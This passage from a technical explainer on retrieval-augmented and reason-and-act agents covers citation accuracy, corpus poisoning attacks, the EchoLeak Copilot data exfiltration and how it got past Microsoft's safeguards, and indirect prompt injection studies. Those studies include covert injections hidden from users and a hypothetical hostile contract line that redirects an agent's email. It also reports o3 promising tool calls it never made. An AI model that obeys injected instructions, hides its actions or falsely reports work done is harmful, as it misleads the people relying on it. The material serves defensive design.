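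Language models can perform this check fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then applied the check to Musique, a test whose questions require combining two to four facts. The check classed 55.4% of the contexts as insufficient, even though the test supplies the passages.

The larger models in the study (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did well with sufficient context, but without it they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made mistakes or abstained even with sufficient context. Leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context, so a system that refused in all of them would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence and had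 the system abstain when the two together looked poor. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%. Training a small model, Mistral 3, to abstain worked less well, because it could lead to more refusals and fewer correct answers.

The easiest approach is to tell the model to abstain when the documents don't support an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context (2026)* tested this on small models, with five passages per question and four versions of each context: intact, partly degraded but still answerable, missing the answer, and misleading. The misleading version replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The models were supposed to abstain in the last two versions, but as the title indicates, prompting failed in the misleading one.

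This is unsurprising, because a well-made false passage looks just like a good one. Two of the tested methods also had the model answer from memory and used that answer for comparison. The comparison might expose a wrong date for a famous battle, but not a wrong notice period in a private contract that the model never saw in training.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A model can also find the right document and then attribute to it something it doesn't contain. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues first released in 2024, provided early evidence by testing retrieval-based legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting both false statements and claims that their cited sources didn't support. Those figures describe products from two years ago, but the distinction between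 a false statement and a bad citation is still useful.

*DeepTRACE (2025)* gives two measures of citation quality. Let $C$ be a table with a row for each statement and a column for each source, with a 1 wherever the answer cites that source for that statement. Let $F$ be a table of the same shape with a 1 wherever the source really does support the statement. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum C\odot F}{\sum C},\qquad \text{thoroughness}=\frac{\sum C\odot F}{\sum F},$$

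where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In a worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7 and thoroughness 4/10. A model that cites only when it is certain will do well on accuracy and badly on thoroughness.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured accuracy in research reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. The links almost always worked, and for the leading commercial models, more than 80% of cited pages were on the right subject. But the pages those models cited supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims attached to them.

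More searching made the citations worse. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims. That share fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse their sources as the number of sources grows. This is a drawback of model-directed retrieval, whose main advantage is that the model can keep searching.

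The absolute figures are probably too harsh. The scoring software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model could lose marks for sentences the citation was never meant to support. Another language model did the judging, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. Because results vary this much, a buyer would do better to measure the rate on the reports they need.

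An assistant can have a perfect citation score and still give false answers. For example, it might report a 90-day notice period and accurately cite a superseded contract, when the current contract sets a different period.

### False text in the collection

PoisonedRAG, by Zou, Geng and colleagues, was the first systematic attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and writes passages that closely match it and state a false answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, recounts that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five.

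That setup is easy for the attacker because, if all five planted passages reach the model, they fill its context and leave no genuine passage to contradict them. The model then answers from the documents, as designed. The test shows that a model will answer from false passages, but not whether it can choose between conflicting sources. Sung and colleagues' results show how much the length of the retrieved list matters. They planted five documents per query in SciFact, and all five reached BM25's top ten every time. That left five places for other documents, and relevant text still appeared for 74.0% of queries, compared with 80.0% before the attack.

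CorruptRAG, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is a harder test because it plants only one passage per question. The passage presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. In the original experiments it succeeded about 95% of the time, but only against plain pipelines. Later single-document results also need careful interpretation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 61% to 91% in *ToxicRAG*, but they used small models and a heavily reduced collection. They indexed at most 127 genuine passages for 100 questions in one dataset, so the system had little correct evidence to find.

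### Korn's comparison of four designs

Korn tested whether some designs resist a single planted passage better than others. The experiment used 921 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini as the model in every design. (The stated exclusions don't quite produce 921, since about 1,070 questions minus 229 leaves 841, but every design faced the same set.)

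In plain retrieval, the system fetched ten passages and the model answered in one step. In the model-directed design, the model could search repeatedly and open individual documents. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argued over several rounds, and another copy wrote the final answer. The recursive design gathered every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600. The model then wrote code to search and compare them, and called itself on selected parts.

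| Design | Passages read | Correct with no attack | Attack success | Wrong under attack | Hedged or no answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 10 | 92.0% | 81.9% | 72.5% | 11.0% |
| Model-directed | 10 per search | 92.4% | 43.8% | 29.3% | 19.2% |
| Debate | 10 | 56.6% | 45.5% | 1.5% | 71.6% |
| Recursive | About 2,600 | 91.5% | 24.4% | 29.2% | 1.7% |

The attack success column covers only questions the design answered correctly without the attack. The last two columns cover all 921 questions, so they include some wrong answers that the attack didn't cause.

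Korn counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's claim and doesn't give the correct answer. This must include hedged answers, which present both claims without choosing. The attack succeeded against the debate design on 478 questions (51.9% of the total), yet that design gave only 14 wrong answers, so nearly all the successes must have been hedges. Hedging also accounts for much of the gap between the model-directed and recursive designs, which gave almost the same number of wrong answers (270 and 269). The recursive design did better because it hedged less and was correct more often, about 69% of the time compared with 51%.

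In the catering task, a hedged answer is much less harmful than a wrong one, because a manager who reads "either 60 or 90 days" will probably open the contract, but may give up on cancelling after reading "90 days".

Korn concludes that architecture, meaning the whole design of the system around the model, made the difference. The comparison only partly supports this. Plain retrieval and debate used the same model and the same ten passages, so the difference between them does come from how the system handled the text. But the debate design avoided wrong answers mostly by not giving definite ones. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had planted anything. Korn's version of the debate design also differs from the published one, which may explain some of this weakness.

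The recursive design's result is harder to explain. Its one planted passage sat among thousands of genuine ones instead of nine, and the extra text may have repeated the correct answer many times. Korn acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this dilution from the benefit of comparing passages with code. He notes in the design's favour that it also resisted ordinary false passages, even though its wide search brought them into the context 94.5% of the time, compared with about 61.5% for a ten-passage search. It therefore didn't succeed by missing the false text, but dilution could still explain the result because genuine passages vastly outnumbered the false one.

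A fair test would give plain retrieval the same passages as the recursive design. About 90% of the recursive design's contexts were too long for GPT-5-mini's 128,000-token window, but the test could use a model with a million-token window. Until then, Korn's results are good evidence that complete designs differ in resistance, but weak evidence that control flow alone explains the difference.

The results for ordinary false passages are more relevant to most companies, because outdated documents are a more common problem for them than attacks. These passages stated the wrong answer without special wording, and Korn treats them as a stand-in for outdated or mistaken entries. When one reached the context, it misled plain retrieval 49.3% of the time, debate 44.7%, the recursive design 16.1% and the model-directed design 14.9%. The model-directed design's extra protection added fairly little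 time, with a median of 11.0 seconds per question, against 6.4 for plain retrieval and 79.5 for the recursive design.

It may protect the catering assistant less than these figures suggest. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several places, so another search can find more support for the right answer, but the current catering contract may be the only document that contains the 60-day period. GPT-5-mini probably also learned many of the Wikipedia answers in training, but it did not learn the contract's terms.

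Persuasive wording caused most of the additional damage from the crafted attack. For the model-directed design, attack success over all questions was 34.5 percentage points higher with the crafted passage than with an ordinary false one. Korn attributes 30.2 of those points to the wording and the rest to the crafted passage reaching the context more often. Of this design's wrong answers, 63% repeated some of the attacker's language about outdated or incorrect sources. This complicates the obvious remedy for superseded contracts, telling the assistant to prefer the latest version, because an attacker can label a forged amendment as the latest. The assistant therefore needs information about a document's status that its author can't write.

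### EchoLeak: private data leaves through the answer

Retrieved text can contain instructions as well as false facts. When an agent uses tools in a loop, these instructions can redirect its actions. Even a system that only searches and answers can leak private data. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, showed this with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak.

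Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot could retrieve material from the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Outsiders couldn't use Copilot, but they could add text to the collection it searched by emailing an employee.

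Aim Labs wrote an email whose instructions appeared to address the employee receiving it rather than the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could return this email alongside internal documents. The instructions caused the model to put sensitive details from its context into a web address in the answer. The employee's browser contacted that address while displaying the answer, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

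Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction that let the page load images only from approved sites. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of these safeguards. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a rule against unapproved emails would have made no difference. If the software that displays an answer also contacts other computers, the answer can cause harm beyond misinforming its reader.

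Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. They also report that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming external messages and introduced options to keep external communications away from Copilot in some contexts. Aim Labs published its account on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks.

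The fix closed this route, but the model still reads private files and outsiders' text together, which Aim Security's cofounder Adir Gruss described to Goldman as the basic design flaw. A year later, researchers at Varonis found SearchLeak, another way to extract data from Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reports that it combined three bugs and needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft says in its advisory that it has fully mitigated that flaw too. Willison (2025) had already seen the same basic pattern in a dozen products, so buyers should expect more cases.

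### Permissions and source records

Document permissions prevent a simpler kind of leak. If the company indexes its salary files with everything else, an employee could find out what a colleague earns by asking the assistant. The search software should therefore give the model only passages that the user is allowed to open, rather than rely on an instruction to the model to keep salaries secret.

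Permissions wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot used the employee's own access rights, which covered both the outside email and the internal files. The harm came from combining them. Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules that also depend on where text came from. For example, once an outsider's email enters the context, the software could exclude confidential files or block all outside links in the answer. In the catering task, blocking outside links would do little harm, but excluding every confidential file might remove the contract itself.

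The software must also enforce its rules everywhere. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, describes a bug, first identified on 21 January 2026, that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential despite rules meant to prevent it. In a statement published by the radio station WFMD, Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves and that the emails were in their Drafts and Sent Items folders. That makes the bug much less serious than a leak to outsiders, but a company that relied on those labels didn't get the protection it had set up.

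Source records help with false and outdated text. For each document, the company records who added it, when, who approved it and which document it replaced. The search software can then exclude an unapproved amendment, or label the old contract "superseded". These records must be separate from the document's text, and outsiders must not be able to edit them.

Filters that look for suspicious wording are a weaker defence, because a good forgery reads like an ordinary document. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that repeated too many words from the query. A very high threshold removed the planted documents that copied the whole query. Lower thresholds could catch less obvious copying, but risked discarding much of the genuine evidence. Research on source records lags behind research on attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)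 found 42 attack papers focused on planting false knowledge among 135 works, but only four defence papers focused on the integrity and origin of the stored documents.

A source record can show where a document came from, but not whether its contents are true. An employee with permission to edit the files can enter the wrong notice period, as can an attacker who takes over that employee's account. The superseded contract also has a valid source record, since both parties signed it. The record helps only if somebody marks the old contract as superseded when the new one takes effect.

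## Alternating reasoning and action

Retrieval can find the notice clause, but the manager also wants the caterer to get a cancellation if there is still time. Whether the assistant should send one depends on what it finds along the way, so a reason-and-act loop suits the task. The harness runs the loop like this:

1. Assemble the context from the instructions, the tool descriptions, the request and the history of the run so far.
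2. Call the model, which reasons in text and then either requests one tool call or gives a final answer.
3. If the model requested a call, execute it.
4. Append the reasoning, the call and the observation to the history.
5. Check the stopping rule. Stop if the model has given an answer or the run has reached its step limit. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A successful run on the catering task takes five rounds.

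| Round | Reasoning | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notice period should be in the catering contract | Search the files for "catering contract notice" | Two contracts, one with 90 days' notice and one with 60 |
| 2 | These conflict, so check which one is in force | Open the 60-day contract | It replaced the 90-day contract and renews on 31 January |
| 3 | Sixty days before 31 January is 2 December; has that passed? | Get today's date | 20 November |
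| 4 | Twelve days remain, so the cancellation should go out | Email the caterer | Sent |
| 5 | Nothing is left to do | None | None; the model tells the manager that twelve days remained and the email has gone |

In round 2, the agent writes out the conflict between the contracts and bases its next call on it. This reasoning changes nothing in the company's files.

### The ReAct experiments

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from an agent that picks an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, given its context $c_t$. They enlarged the set to

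$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. An action $\hat a_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It doesn't affect the environment and returns no observation, but it joins the context, so $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat a_t)$ and later choices can depend on it.

The main model was Google's PaLM-540B, with its weights frozen. It learned the format from a few complete, human-written trajectories in the prompt: six for HotpotQA, three for FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), two for each type of ALFWorld chore, and one for WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. On HotpotQA and FEVER, which both use Wikipedia, the model generated a thought before every action. On ALFWorld and WebShop, which can take dozens of actions, the model's output determined when a thought appeared.

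Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the Wikipedia tool crude. It could return the first five sentences of a page with a given title, or find the next sentence on the page containing a given string. They built the baselines from the same example trajectories, removing the thoughts to make an action-only prompt and the actions and observations to make a reasoning-only prompt.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
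|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Reasoning only, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Action only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points lower than reasoning without access to Wikipedia. That gap is too small to mean much. Yao and colleagues' code repository lists 29.4% for ReAct with the same model on 500 random questions, and a sample of that size has a standard error of about two points. Even a tie is surprising, though, because HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia.

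Yao and colleagues compared how reasoning alone and ReAct fail by reading 200 trajectories, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method. Invented facts, or faulty reasoning built on them, caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. Reasoning errors were more common with ReAct, making up 47% of its failures, and included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful. Most of the rest were correct answers worded differently from the reference.

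The two methods fail differently, so it makes sense to combine them. One combination ran ReAct first and used the majority vote if ReAct hadn't answered within seven steps. The other ran the vote first and used ReAct if fewer than half of the attempts agreed. These combinations were the best methods on both tasks, but on HotpotQA most of the improvement came from voting, which scored 33.4% without any searches.

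ReAct's advantage was much larger on the other two tasks. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71% of the ALFWorld chores, against 45% for the best action-only prompt and 37% for a system trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per type of chore. On WebShop, it bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% for action only and 60% for expert humans. A model can answer some Wikipedia questions from memory, but it has to look to find out which cabinet holds the pepper shaker in an unfamiliar kitchen or what is in the catering contract.

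ReAct's success rate also depended on the examples in the prompt. It ranged from 48% to 71% across the six ALFWorld prompts, which used different pairs of examples or put them in a different order.

### Did the reasoning produce the gains?

Yao and colleagues' experiments can no longer be rerun exactly. *Towards Autonomous Agents* notes that one of their models, PaLM-540B, isn't publicly available and that OpenAI shut down the other, a version of GPT-3, in January 2024. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) therefore tested the idea on newer models. They used the same ALFWorld chores and changed only the two examples in the prompt.

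| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All the reasoning moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| One example from a different type of chore | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from a different type of chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

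The last row is the most damaging because the types of chore share most of their actions, so an agent that had learned a general method should have coped. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting one object away and then had to put away two. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely copying from similar examples, and that the credit for their performance belongs to whoever picked those examples.

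Their evidence that the reasoning itself didn't matter is weaker. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, fell from 56.6% to 30% when a stock phrase replaced the reasoning. GPT-4 and Opus each attempted only 60 chores, so differences of ten points could be chance. The model also still received an observation after every action when the reasoning was moved to the start, so the loop remained in place.

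Yao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but their baseline partly answers the criticism. The action-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed, so similarity between examples and chores can't explain why those prompts did so much worse. Both findings can be true. The early models needed examples that closely matched the task, and PaLM did better when those examples included reasoning.

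### What remains of the original format

The critique applies less directly to current agents because builders now rarely write example trajectories. Yao and colleagues had already found that training could replace these examples. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on smaller versions of PaLM. After training on 3,000 successful trajectories, it was the best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

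Model suppliers now do this training themselves. OpenAI inserts the developer's tool descriptions into the prompt in a syntax that its models learned in training. It warns that adding examples may make reasoning models perform worse. Its models can also request several calls in one reply, which saves rounds when the calls are independent, such as checking the date and searching the files. But the model writes all the calls before it sees the results, so a harness should not let it request the contract and the cancellation email in the same reply.

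Reasoning has also moved into training. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models* says o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, and Search-R1 used the same kind of training for searches. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* advises developers not to ask these models to plan before each call, because extra prompting for reasoning can hurt performance. Anthropic's "think" tool was an intermediate step that let a model stop partway through a response and consider whether it had the information it needed. This closely resembles Yao and colleagues' idea of a thought as an action.

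Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the current arrangement with a question about sales. The model has to multiply 150 units by $50 and compare the result with average monthly revenue from a database. With thinking between calls switched off, the model thinks once, uses the calculator, queries the database and answers, whereas with it on, the model also thinks after each result. The conversation still contains the ReAct sequence of thought, action and observation, as three kinds of block, but the model doesn't need to be prompted to follow it.

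The harness has to send the reasoning back with each observation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports that this improved SWE-bench results by about 3%. Builders have lost some control in exchange. Yao and colleagues could correct an agent mid-run by editing its thoughts, whereas Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks unmodified. OpenAI shows users only summaries of the reasoning, so a manager reviewing the catering run may see every call and observation in full but not all the reasoning that led to them.

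### What a run costs

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole history every time. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $k$ more. Call number $i$ then reads $P+(i-1)k$ tokens, and a run of $n$ calls reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(P+(i-1)k\big)=nP+\frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With $P=2{,}000$, $k=500$ and $n=20$, the total is 40,000 + 95,000 = 135,000 tokens, although the last call reads only 11,500. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the run to 40 calls raises the total to 470,000. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the models also read far more than they wrote. For 134 chores they read about 14 million tokens and wrote about 150,000, or roughly 104,000 read and 1,100 written per chore.

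Prompt caching makes most of this rereading cheap. The supplier stores its intermediate computations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. If each call caches the new part of the history, a run pays a write price $w$ once for every token and a read price $r$ each time it reuses one:

$$w\big(P+(n-1)k\big)+r\left((n-1)P+\frac{k(n-1)(n-2)}{2}\right).$$

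Anthropic's *Pricing* sets $w$ at 1.25 times the normal input price for a cache that lasts five minutes. For Claude Opus 5.5, $r$ is 0.05 times the normal price of $4 per million tokens. The 20-call run would cost $0.54 in input without caching and about $0.08 with it, a saving of 85%. Long pauses reduce the saving. If the manager takes ten minutes to approve the email, the cache expires and the next call has to write the whole history again at 1.25 times the normal price.

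Measured savings are in a similar range. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran research agents on four models and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. Most of the savings came from the agents' 10,000-token system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start), so an agent with short instructions and long search results might get a different figure. Caching everything can also add delay. It made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to start its reply, while caching only the system prompt made it 30.9% faster.

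A small change near the start of the prompt can eliminate the whole saving, because the match has to be exact. Lumer and colleagues warn against putting the current time or a user's details early in the system prompt, or changing the list of tools during a run. The catering assistant gets the date from a tool, so the date goes at the end of the history and the start stays the same.

### Summarising the history

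Caching lowers the price of a long history but doesn't shorten it. The model still has to find what matters among old search results, and eventually the history won't fit in the context window. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces older steps with a summary. In the notation of *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction starts when the history's length $\ell(H^t)$ reaches $\alpha L_{\max}$, a chosen fraction of that window.

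If the harness in the example summarises the first ten steps in 500 tokens, the model reads 97,000 tokens over the run instead of 135,000. The 97,000 includes the 7,000 it reads to write the summary. With caching at Opus 5.5's prices, however, summarising makes a run this short slightly more expensive, because generating the summary and then caching it both add to the cost.

A summary can also leave out something the agent needs. The harness may keep the full record in storage, but in later steps the model no longer sees whatever the summary omitted (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Rules are especially at risk. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on rules that they always followed while the rules were visible. After compaction, they broke the rules 30% of the time. The rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when it kept the rule. Chen attributes this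 to summaries being written to help the task continue, which makes standing policies seem unimportant.

Ordinary test scores may not reveal this. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), forcing models with million-token windows to summarise early barely changed their task scores, but on average about a third of the rules were missing after the first summary and about two thirds after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The catering assistant's summary might similarly keep the instruction to cancel the contract but omit the manager's request to see the email first.

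Chen's remedy is to copy the rules word for word into the shortened context, which brought violations back to 0% and took about 47 tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two further options: keeping the latest turns verbatim and replacing the default instructions for writing the summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how a harness can also delete old tool results by rule, without changing the user's instructions. An important rule, such as requiring approval for outgoing email, belongs in the harness's code, where no summary can remove it.

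### The builder's choices

Tool descriptions are part of $P$, so every call includes them. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens, which over 20 calls would add 132,000 tokens to the example and nearly double its total. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools and letting the model search for the rest when it needs them. Its o3 and o4-mini guide also recommends putting the most important rules first in a tool's description, which raised accuracy by 6% in a test with a text-search tool.

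OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already has. The catering assistant's email tool could take the caterer's address from the company's supplier records and let the model write only the message. The model then can't mistype the address, and hostile text in a contract can't change it.

A builder can record how many steps successful runs take and set the step limit a little above that. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA because more didn't help, and fewer than 1% of the correct runs used all seven. When a run hits the limit, the harness should show the manager which state-changing calls have already succeeded, because simply restarting the run could send the caterer a second cancellation.

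An agent's run usually ends when the model gives an answer, a stopping rule Microsoft describes in its guide to calling functions. This leaves the model to judge its own work. OpenAI warns that o3 sometimes promised to call a tool later without doing so. Under the usual rule, that promise ends the run, and the manager reads that a cancellation will go out when none will. A few lines of code can prevent this by checking the email log before the harness reports success.

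A second model can check tasks that code can't. In *DeReAct*, Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model approve each action. Another kept a list of facts supported by observations and rejected final answers that the list didn't support. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified and on GAIA, a set of questions that require search and reasoning. Single-attempt success rose by about 7 points with Qwen3-Coder-480B and by 4 to 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hardly changed with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. A weak checker can be worse than none. On GAIA, Opus's success rate fell by 3 to 5 points when the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its answers.

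When guesses count as successes, success rates understate the value of checking answers. With Opus on GAIA, there were questions where the checked version rejected an answer and then failed. The plain loop got 15.6% of these questions right, but only a fifth of those correct answers rested on evidence. A correct guess raises the test score, but a manager using it to decide whether to cancel a contract can't tell that it is correct.

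The agent should also ask the user when only the user has the missing information, for example if both contracts are undated and the files don't show which is in force. It should ask before taking an action it can't undo, unless the user has clearly authorised it. OpenAI recommends telling the model to ask for clarification instead of guessing an argument. How well this works depends on the model. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* noted that its larger 2025 models asked for clarification when needed, while the smaller Haiku models might fill in missing details themselves. A company that switches to a cheaper model should check that its agent still asks.

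## How a reason-and-act loop goes wrong

Every observation in a loop can change the next action, and a line that enters the context in round 2 can still influence round 5. The catering assistant needs to adjust its actions in this way to find the contract in force, but a forged document, an outdated file or the model's own mistake can redirect it just as easily.

The damage can also go beyond a wrong answer. EchoLeak had to get private data out through how an answer was displayed, but an agent with an email tool can send the data directly.

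### A hostile line in the contract file

Suppose the caterer adds a line to the contract before sending it. The line looks like part of the termination procedure and directs notices to an address that nobody monitors. The assistant reads the line in round 2, when it opens the 60-day contract. In round 4 it emails the cancellation to that address, the tool returns "Sent", and the assistant tells the manager that the cancellation has gone out. Nobody reads the email, so the contract renews on 31 January.

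The model has little chance of spotting this from the wording, because real contracts often specify where notices must go, and a careful assistant should follow such a clause. If the harness takes the caterer's address from the supplier records instead, this attack fails, but others still work. For example, a different line could ask the assistant to attach rival caterers' quotes. The email would then go to the correct address, and the caterer would receive its competitors' prices.

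### How often injections work

In an early test, GPT-4 in a ReAct loop followed instructions injected into tool results 24% of the time. The test used InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases by Zhan and colleagues, and Rashidi recounts the result in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest. InjecAgent also always put the hostile text in the first tool result, whereas a real attacker may control only a file that the agent opens later.

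Rashidi therefore varied the position. The experiment used 20 office scenarios, each of which an agent could complete with three tool calls in a set order. The attacker's goal was to steal calendar entries or files, redirect emails, raise somebody's access rights or delete data. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a state-changing call or a web search. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 20 runs for each position.

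| Position of the hostile text | Followed it | Reached it but didn't follow | Ended before reaching it | Success in all runs | Success in runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second tool result | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third tool result | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |

Most of the fall from 60% to 20% came from runs that ended early. In one scenario, the user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent checked the calendar and answered without calling the contacts tool that held the hostile text. When runs did reach the text in the second result, the attack worked about as often as in the first. The 29% for the third result is two runs out of seven, too few to show that the model had become more resistant.

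The catering assistant would still be vulnerable to hostile text in a later tool result, because it has to open the contract to answer. The closest scenarios in the experiment are the four in which the attacker wanted to steal a file's contents. Most required the agent to find a file and then read it, and the attack succeeded in three of the four when the hostile text was in the second result. Rashidi suggests cleaning the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks happened there. That advice suits tasks that often end after one call. In the catering task, it would clean the list of search results but not the contract.

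Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injections at any position. However, when the injected text was in the first result, Haiku made no tool calls in nine of the 20 runs, so it never saw the attack. It resisted in the other 11, but that is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 24%. Only 18 of all 120 Haiku runs included more than one call, so the zeros for later positions are almost no evidence of resistance there.

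The wording of the attack probably mattered too. When the attack text was in the first result, a plain instruction succeeded in five of 20 runs and one assigning the model a new role succeeded in 15. Rashidi compared each wording only with the original, authoritative one and found no significant difference. Comparing the least and most successful wordings gives $p\approx0.004$ by Fisher's exact test, which remains significant after allowing for the six possible comparisons. Testing a single wording can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a model's resistance.

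### Injections the user never notices

The attack success rate counts what the agent did, not what the user learned about it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, split it into covert successes, which leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and overt successes, which the reply reveals:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\text{covert success rate}+\text{overt success rate}.$$

They tested four older models on 949 pairs of user task and attack from AgentDojo, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack. The table shows the results without any defence for an attack they designed to stay hidden.

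| Model | All successes | Covert successes | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

To find out why some successes stay hidden, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of earlier attacks. In 68% of the covert cases, the agent carried out the injected action and then went back to the user's task, while in 71% of the overt cases it ended the run straight after the injected action. They attribute the difference to the final reply's tendency to describe whatever the agent did last, though about a third of the covert cases don't fit this explanation. They also tested it directly by altering the earlier attacks to steer the agent back to the user's task, and covert successes rose for every attack and model they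 tried.

In the catering task, the assistant could read the contract, email the rival quotes to an outsider, and then send the cancellation as asked. It could then truthfully report that twelve days remained and that the cancellation had been sent. Defences that stop some attacks may not make the remaining ones easier to notice. With Qwen3, checking whether each call served the user's task cut the attack success rate to 11.2%, but covert attacks accounted for 10.8 of those percentage points.

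The manager therefore needs a second report that the model doesn't write. The harness executes the calls, so it can attach a list of every email sent, with recipients and attachments. The manager can then see if two emails went out when only one was requested.

### How well frontier models resist

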